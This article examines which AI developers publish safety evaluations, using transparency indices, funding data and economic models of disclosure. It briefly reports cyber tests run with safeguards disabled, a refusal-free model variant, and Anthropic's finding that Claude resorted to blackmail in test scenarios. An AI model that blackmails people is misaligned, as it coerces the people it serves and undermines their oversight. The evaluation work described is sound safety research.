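# Who publishes AI safety evaluations, and how more companies could be brought to share their results

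## AI safety evaluations and the people who run them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's potentially harmful abilities or tendencies, or of how well its safeguards work. The companies that build AI models run these tests before release. Government institutes, specialist firms, non-profits and university researchers also run evaluations, sometimes with the company's help. The results affect whether a company releases a model, who may use it and under what restrictions, and they have begun to affect the law. For most of the field's short history, though, companies have decided for themselves what to test and how much to disclose.

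### From a question to a score

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the British government, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to test whether an AI model could take over a company's computer network without human guidance. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. For its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model from the American company Anthropic, access to the network and instructions to attack it. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model averaged 16.

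AISI concluded from this score only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation, so AISI did not take the failure as proof that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

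Evaluators also have to choose what to test, which takes more thought than scoring the results. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise designers to start from the decision the test will inform, describe the threat, pick the capability that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and then set the level at which that capability becomes dangerous. Their running example is an official deciding whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. If the official worries mainly about insiders, testing whether the model can help scout a target from outside is of little use, since an employee already knows the place. A better test is whether the model can help someone move between machines within the network, and a sensible danger level might be doing so without being detected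 by standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle that level at the design stage, because a dispute about what counts as dangerous does far more damage after the results are known.

### What the tests measure

The Last Ones is a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could give serious help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Many such tests are simpler than a simulated network. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, consists of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, much of it troubleshooting failed experiments. In April 2026 SecureBio had access for a week to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a model from the American company OpenAI. The model scored 52.0%, above every human expert who had taken the test, although the experts often answer only some of the questions.

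Social-impact evaluations cover a different set of harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers seven: bias and stereotyping, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. An outsider can measure bias by questioning the model, but only the developer can give an authoritative account of what training cost or how it treated the moderators. Researchers study the two kinds of evaluation fairly separately. Reuel and colleagues, for example, left joint reports by AISI and similar evaluators out of their data because those reports deal with subjects like biosecurity. A company that is said to publish its safety evaluations may therefore publish a great deal of one kind and almost nothing of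 the other.

A score also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or extra training. AISI let Mythos Preview read and write up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on each attempt at The Last Ones. The model was still improving when it hit that limit, so three successes in ten is best read as a minimum. Developers have an incentive to put less effort into elicitation, because doing so produces a lower and more reassuring score. An outside evaluator who runs out of time also gets a lower score.

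Evaluations also differ in which version of the model is tested. A pre-mitigation test measures the model before the developer applies its safeguards, and a post-mitigation test measures it afterwards. These safeguards include filters around the model that block certain requests and training that teaches the model itself to refuse. For the tests behind SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the biological filters and also supplied a "railfree" variant that had not learned to refuse. On one task with clear potential for misuse, the railfree variant scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, while the version that OpenAI meant to launch refused outright. The railfree result shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, while the refusal is what an ordinary customer gets.

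SecureBio later tested the safeguards and found that the released model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless ones. Developers also publish such figures. OpenAI reported that Astra, a later model, refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mixing the two kinds of result misleads readers. SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about whether GPT-5.5 refused dangerous requests less often than its predecessor, because the older model was tested with filters on and the newer one with them off. The same caution applies to a result from late 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over in every completed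 run, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards disabled and warns that they do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

### Who runs the tests

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define "near" as no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples. When such a company tests its own model, the test is called a first-party evaluation. The company usually summarises the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. The card may rely on earlier assessments. For example, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is no more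 capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged the risk of Fable 5 acting against its operators' wishes to be very low.

Many smaller developers work behind the frontier. Some of them, along with a few large companies, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can also remove these models' safeguards, so the pre-mitigation score is more informative for them. Developers of open-weight models can borrow tests instead of writing their own. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that an open-weight programming model from Meta does no better than other open models on SecureBio's questions.

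A third-party evaluation is one that somebody outside the company runs. The main outsiders are these:

- METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own.
- Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive or scheme against the people using them.
- SecureBio tests biological knowledge and laboratory skills.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave and why.
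- Irregular and Gray Swan are commercial. Irregular specialises in cyberattacks, Gray Swan in misuse, safeguards and cheating by AI agents.
- AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.
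- Academics mostly test models that are already on the market. Some work without the company's permission, and so have an interest in a safe harbour, a promise or rule that protects people from legal or other penalties if they act within stated conditions.

Two newer arrangements come up often. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set safety criteria. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to allow embedded evaluators.

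### What "sharing results" can mean

A company that says it shares its results may be sharing the score, the method, the underlying evidence, or the decision it based on them.

Scores are the easiest evaluation results to share, but also the easiest to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same score SecureBio found for GPT-5.5. But SecureBio's score is for the full test, including pictures, while the Beam report compares its score with a human score of 21.1% on the text-only questions, so the match may mean very little. The results for GPT-6 Astra are a clearer example. AISI found that the model beat the hardest simulated network every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. These results don't necessarily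 conflict, since Irregular's suite requires the model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. But someone who saw only one of them would get a rather different idea of the model depending on which one it was.

A score depends on the test method, which includes the task, the number of attempts, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and whether safeguards were on. To check the score, another expert would also need the underlying evidence, meaning the test questions, the model's answers and the logs of each attempt. There can be good reasons to withhold this evidence. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes scores and methods for 78 model releases but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, because a model trained on the questions can answer from memory. Outsiders therefore have to take the scoring on trust.

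The decision is what the company did about the result. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety policy. Models at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Earlier models had reached only "High". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models records a different kind of decision. The company released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

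Companies are rarely this open when the bad news comes from outside. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. For 154 of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell.

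Each of the four can go to the public, a government, a competitor or an outside evaluator, and these audiences may receive the results of the same test in different forms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Contracts with outside evaluators may give the company a redaction right, which lets it remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. In its safety policy, Amazon mentions sharing findings about its models with other AI companies and promises the public "information about" its evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy only 25% for sharing results, partly because information about an assessment is less than the assessment itself. As one remedy, *Evaluation Cards*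 (2026) proposes a reporting template that records which audiences received the results at each stage and which tests the evaluator ran but never reported.

### How publication became customary

The practice of publishing safety evaluations began with documentation for engineers. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recounts that researchers proposed model cards, short descriptions of a single model, in 2018, and that Meta later formalised the broader system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole product. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier tentatively identifies the first system card for a well-known product as the one for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published another with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed.

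Governments then asked companies to promise what some were already doing. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the companies agreed to publish a report with each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run and any dangerous capabilities they could responsibly disclose. This covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose new models stayed behind the frontier had not promised to report on them. The seven also agreed to work towards sharing information on risks with one another and with governments. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted at the time that the industry forum that followed started without Amazon, Meta and Inflection.

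Later that year, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given AISI the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The next round of commitments came in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 16 organisations, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and more joined by February 2025. The signatories mainly agreed to publish a safety framework, a document stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they approached them. The text repeats the 2023 promise to report capabilities and limitations but leaves out the wording about publishing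 the evaluations themselves. It also lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Such a commercial loss is a disclosure cost, meaning a loss that comes from publishing a result rather than from how good or bad the result is. Companies were to share more detailed information with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The text doesn't say who judges when a company may withhold information, and neither the 2023 nor the 2024 commitments carried a penalty.

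### Why it matters who publishes

AI companies began publishing safety results voluntarily. Reuel and colleagues observe that buyers and officials now commonly rely on the figures in a system card instead of running their own tests. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose a systemic risk, and Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. Yet *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies still largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays for it and which results are published.

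Because of that control, outsiders can't distinguish a model whose developer tested it without disclosing this from one that nobody tested. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 releases by leading Chinese companies, a count reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have tested the others in private.

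## Counting who publishes evaluations and who does not

SemiAnalysis calculated its 3.6% figure by counting releases. A company that releases a dozen minor versions of one model is counted a dozen times, so the share of Chinese companies that have ever published a safety result could be much higher. The wider claim, that a few companies publish most of the world's safety evaluations, also depends on choices about whom and what to count.

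### Choosing what to count

Counting who publishes evaluations requires a list of the companies that could have published them, and researchers have used very different lists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and picked them mainly because they had the most capable models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Reuel and colleagues included 54 developers in their study of social-impact evaluations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers only the 12 companies that had published a framework, so a company without one can't get a bad score. Publishing tends to look normal when a list includes only a few leading companies, but rare when the list is long.

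It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. A system card may describe dozens of tests, and a test may be anything from a multiple-choice quiz to a month of work by experts. Anyone counting must also decide how to credit joint work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) splits each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Before that adjustment, the 1,178 papers it covers on AI safety and reliability comprised 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Whether universities or companies appear to lead therefore depends on whether one counts papers or citations. The study also left out system cards, so its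 figures are of little use for counting who publishes test results.

The publisher, the tester and the funder of an evaluation may be three different organisations. For example, a developer's system card might report a test by a non-profit that depends on a foundation's grants. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats model providers, evaluation providers and funders as separate actors with different goals, information and decision-making powers. Counting only one type of actor can mislead, since a field with dozens of testers may still depend on one or two funders.

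### A measure of concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works for evaluations too. Square each publisher's share of the total, then add up the squares. Suppose five companies publish 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5% of all evaluations:

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.295

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized publishers that would produce the same concentration, about 3.4 in this example. The example has five publishers, but the two small ones have little effect on the index. The index would be 1 if one company published everything and 0.2 if all five published equally.

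Companies that publish nothing do not affect the index, because each has a share of zero and adds nothing to the sum. Adding twenty such companies to the example would leave the index at 0.295. The proportion of companies that publish nothing is therefore worth reporting alongside the index.

### Who runs and funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 frontier system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about 166 by outside evaluators, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases developers fund the evaluators who help to test their models.

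These figures cover only the tests that developers report in their cards. Tests that a university team runs months after a model's release usually won't appear there, so the true internal share could be lower than 68%. It could also be higher, because companies can leave their own tests out.

METR is a good example of an outside evaluator that appears repeatedly. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations done in partnership with developers, including those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a count of cash grants would miss that support.

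The ICML paper also found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly fund the outside evaluators, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would predict. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough sums, although it covers AI safety as a whole and may count some money twice because funders also give through one another. In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million, Longview Philanthropy $60 million, Macroscopic $30 million and the OpenAI Foundation nothing. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient, $350 million from Longview, $100 million from Macroscopic and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient's share of the four would then fall from 82% to 59%, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to a developer, would have started giving.

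A map of donors would not show financial ties other than grants, such as stock holdings. Epoch AI's *Support us* page discloses that the research group, which tracks AI progress, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio.

### How much developers report on social impacts

Reuel and colleagues read 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources (183 in the paper's first version). Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, a developer reported on its own models and on other companies' models. The team scored the reporting on each of seven subjects from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

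For each subject, the table shows the share of release reports that had nothing on it and the number of results from outsiders. One result is one source's finding about one version of a model.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotyping | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
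| Environmental impact | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outside evaluators have done a lot of testing for sensitive content, which is also the subject developers report on most often. These evaluators have produced nothing on labour, where they depend on what developers disclose.

Developers' reporting scored 0.77 on average, against 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a release report gets a zero for every subject it skips, while an outside study is in the data only because it tested something. Companies' release reports average 0.56, but about two-thirds of the entries for release reports are blank, so the average is roughly 1.7 for the subjects they do cover. Omission therefore seems to explain about half of the gap, and thinner reporting the rest.

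If each release report in these data counts once, the Herfindahl index of concentration is about 0.039, equivalent to 26 equal publishers, so publication is hardly concentrated. But many of the reports contain almost nothing on social impacts. Weighting each developer's reports by their average score nearly doubles the index to about 0.075, equivalent to 13 equal publishers. Google, OpenAI and Meta issued 22% of the reports but supplied about 40% of the detail. Eleven of the 54 developers, including xAI, Tencent and SenseTime, scored zero on everything. A different sample of models would change these numbers, but detail would probably still be more concentrated than reports.

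Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined over time, particularly on environmental impact and bias. The evidence is much stronger for environmental impact, where the average score fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. Bias scores fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the next. Each quarter contains a different mix of companies, so it's safer to follow one company over time. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Google's and Anthropic's reports show similar declines.

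### Ranking the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about how open they are. Many of the questions concern training data, computing power or usage policies, so a company can score high without publishing many safety tests. In 2025, scores ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025.

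The method changed each time, so the rise and sharp fall in scores are hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounts for much of the improvement. For 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that had not submitted a report. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to submit one.

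Some of the decline is probably real. New questions could easily explain the two to six points that Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost from 2024 to 2025, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37, more than two-thirds of its score. The best evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that still ranks near the top, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

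The AI Safety Index relates more closely to safety evaluations. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's overall grade and two of its six component grades.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
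| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | D- |

The Risk Assessment column is a better guide to who publishes evaluations than the Information Sharing column, despite the latter's name. Risk Assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, how openly a company describes its elicitation, and whether outsiders test the model before release. Information Sharing includes whether a company publishes its chatbot's standing instructions, whether it has signed voluntary codes, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That endorsement is a policy position and has little to do with disclosure.

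*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition in December 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, four have since dropped a grade or more, three have stayed level, and only Meta has improved. The Future of Life Institute kept most of its criteria but added two, on safety incidents and military use, and also added a panellist. Each reviewer also decides how much weight to give each criterion. A change from C+ to C may therefore mean very little. xAI's fall from D to F is harder to dismiss, and it came in the same edition for which the company stopped answering the institute's survey.

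Safety frameworks get low marks as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not whether they keep those promises.

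### Chinese, open-weight and smaller developers

Chinese companies generally publish less than American ones. In the social-impact data, release reports from China average 0.31 and those from the United States average 0.72. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, although Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had agreed at Seoul to publish one. But Chinese companies vary in what they disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek's social-impact reporting scored 0.77, above OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, even though DeepSeek got an F for Risk Assessment.

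Nationality also doesn't explain the lowest grades well. Mistral, a French company that had made the same promise at Seoul, finished below every Chinese company in the AI Safety Index. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the Western custom of publishing voluntary documents.

Companies that release a model's weights do not always publish its test results. Wan and colleagues found that open developers were more transparent than closed ones on average, but among the open developers, transparency scores averaged 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs and 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. Open weights make it easier for outsiders to produce the missing results. Alibaba's own release reports average only 0.33 on social impacts, but outsiders had produced 134 results on sensitive content for its models, compared with 127 for Google's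 and 101 for Anthropic's.

Smaller developers are the hardest group to describe because their position depends so much on the measure. AI21 Labs and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, are among the three most transparent companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. But they score only 0.29 and 0.14 in the social-impact data, which include one model from each. Cohere came last for its safety framework but scored 1.0 on social impacts, well above most of the large companies. Non-profit and academic developers do comparatively well on environmental impact.

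A small developer that publishes nothing may also have nobody else checking its models, because outside researchers tend to study famous ones. The Chinese company iFLYTEK scored zero across three models, and the outside literature contained three results about them.

### What the counts miss

SemiAnalysis's caveat about private testing applies to all these studies. When Meta's bias reporting becomes vague, Meta may have stopped testing for bias or only stopped describing the tests. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

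Another problem with a sample of system cards is that it leaves out companies that issue none. The 68% internal share in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* would be the same if a hundred other developers had released models without a card. The figure is useful for judging how much companies that publish also rely on outsiders, but it doesn't measure how common publishing is. A list of releases, like the one SemiAnalysis used, is a better starting point for that.

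A long report may also contain little evidence. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully developers described their tests without judging the tests' quality, so a poor test can get full marks if it is clearly described. Wan and colleagues found that flagship models usually undergo a wide range of evaluations, but that companies often explain too little for others to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model answered from memory.

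## Working out why a company stays silent

A company that publishes no safety results may have bad ones, have none, or have good ones but stand to lose something by sharing them. Economists have long studied the same problem in other markets, for example when restaurants don't post their hygiene grades. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand and help judge which explanation is more likely for a given company.

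### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose every AI model has a safety score from 0 to 100, with higher being safer. Companies are spread evenly along the scale, and buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay each of them 50, so every company above 50 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then know that the silent companies are all in the bottom half and pay them only 25, which would give companies between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. The price for silent companies would drop to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing and buyers correctly took silence to mean the worst.

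The argument needs several things to be true at once:

- Buyers can verify a published result, so a company with a score of 30 can't announce 90.
- Publishing is free.
- Buyers know that the company has a result.
- Buyers care about the score, notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list further conditions, including a single well-defined scale of quality and no strategic rivalry between sellers. Real markets often fall short. Many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when the law required it, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well, according to Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*

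### When publishing has a cost

Trade secrets, hazardous details, legal liability and competition law can all make publication costly, whatever the score. Call this disclosure cost c, in the same units as the price. A company with the borderline score t does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent. It gets t − c if it publishes and the average score of the silent companies if it doesn't, which is t/2 because their scores are spread evenly between 0 and t. Setting t − c equal to t/2 gives t = 2c.

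If a company would lose 10 points by publishing, it stays silent when its score is below 20. A company with a score of 15, for example, would end up with 5 points by publishing and 10 by staying silent. If the loss is more than 50 points, even a company with a perfect score stays silent. A company that shows its results to a government but not to the public probably faces a loss from publishing, since it evidently has results to show.

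A cost doesn't always stop unravelling, though. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that it may not when a few products are extremely bad, because they lower the silent group's average so much that even a mediocre company will disclose despite the cost. The example's even spread of scores rules out such extremes, and that may be a poor assumption for AI. The paper also lets the cost vary between companies in ways that outsiders can't see. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted this version to managers' earnings forecasts and found a high average cost and large differences between firms. The forecasts also included a lot of bad news, which a model with one fixed cost can't explain. If AI companies differ as much, some of the silent ones have quite good results and some of those that publish have poor ones.

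### When some companies have no result

A company can prove that it has a test result by showing it, but it can't easily prove that it has none, so a company with a bad result can pass for one that never tested. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used doubt about whether managers have information to explain why they withhold it even when releasing it would not hurt the business.

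Suppose publishing is free again, but a share q of companies has no result. Their true scores average 50, like everyone's. A tested company hides if its score is below the price that buyers pay for silence, so the borderline score t must equal the average score of the whole silent group. The untested companies pull that average above t, and the hiding companies pull it below. The two pulls balance when

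q × (50 − t) = (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)

The left side is the share of companies that haven't tested, times how far their average exceeds t. The right side is the share that tested and scored below t, times how far below t they scored on average. Solving for t gives 100√q/(1+√q).

If a quarter of companies have no result, t is 33. Out of 100 companies, 25 have nothing to publish and another 25 (a third of the 75 that tested) are hiding a score below 33, so half are silent. The untested companies average 50 and the ones hiding a score average about 17. Together they average about 33, so buyers are right to pay a silent company 33.

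The total share of silent companies always comes out as √q, which leads to a useful result about what silence means:

| Companies with no result | All silent companies | Price of silence | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 25% | 50% | 33 | 50% |
| 81% | 90% | 47 | 10% |

A silent company is probably hiding results if nearly every company runs safety tests, but if hardly any do, it probably has no results to hide, and buyers treat it almost as an average company. Taken literally, the model implies that companies hid results for only about 4% of the silent Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted. This is probably too low, because the model leaves out the cost of publishing.

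The two obstacles reinforce each other. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. When the cost is 10 and 25% of companies are untested, the borderline rises to 44 and 58% of companies say nothing.

### When a company can choose not to test

So far we have taken the share of untested companies as given, but companies decide whether to test. Suppose a test costs 5 and a company doesn't yet know its score. If buyers assumed that nobody tests, they would pay 50 for silence. The company could then test in secret, publish a score above 50 and withhold a lower one. It would get 75 on average half the time and 50 the other half, which averages 62.5. After paying for the test it would have 57.5, more than the 50 it would get without testing. Every company and buyer can work this out, so buyers stop paying 50 for silence, and all the companies end up testing and publishing.

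If the law requires companies to publish whatever they find, a company can no longer hide a bad score, so a test brings it 50 on average and costs 5. If everyone obeys the law, a company that publishes nothing must have no results, so buyers pay it 50. It therefore does better not to test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes this paradox, in which only mandatory disclosure leads a seller to decline to test and disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose every finding.

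Tougher enforcement doesn't remove the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a company that risks a fine if it conceals what it has found. Under stricter enforcement, the company reports less selectively, but it also searches less for information. Rules could require companies to test as well as to publish, but an AI developer could still make little effort to draw out its model's capabilities during testing and report a reassuring score.

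If the test costs 20 instead of 5, buyers' expectations determine whether companies test, even without a law. When buyers expect no tests, a company earns 50 by staying silent and only 42.5 by testing in secret, so nobody tests. If buyers expect every company to test, staying silent earns nothing and testing earns 30, so everybody does. Both situations last because companies do what buyers expect. This may partly explain why system cards are normal among the leading developers and rare elsewhere, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

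### Whether people read silence as bad news

Jin and colleagues tested the unravelling argument on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds of a game in pairs. In each round one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for being close and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a sender was in much the same position as a company with a test score. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and guessers should guess 1 when the sender says nothing.

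Senders revealed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80%, but 2s only 44.5% and 1s only 11%. Guessers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. When they got no feedback between rounds, their average guess after silence was over 2.2, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by hiding it. In a version with numbers up to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.4, while the average hidden number was 2.6. Senders' estimates of how guessers would react to silence were accurate on average.

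Raising the stakes tenfold did not make the guessers' mistakes noticeably less costly. Telling them the true number after every round did help, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Someone who buys an AI model from a silent company rarely gets such feedback, because nobody later reveals the missing score.

A minority of trusting buyers can keep some companies silent even when publishing is free. If a quarter of the buyers in the worked example assume a silent company has the average score of 50, and the rest reason correctly, companies scoring below 20 stay silent. The same companies would stay silent if all buyers reasoned correctly but disclosure cost 10.

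### What developers give as their reasons

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, mainly about social-impact evaluations. One interviewee at a for-profit company said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are compulsory. The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Toxic content gets far more attention, apparently because companies already manage it as a risk to their reputation.

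Fear of looking bad explains a company's silence only if staying silent looks better than publishing the result. These developers evidently think it does, and the experiment suggests they are often right. Publishing can even make a company look worse than rivals that stay silent. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and some press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude.

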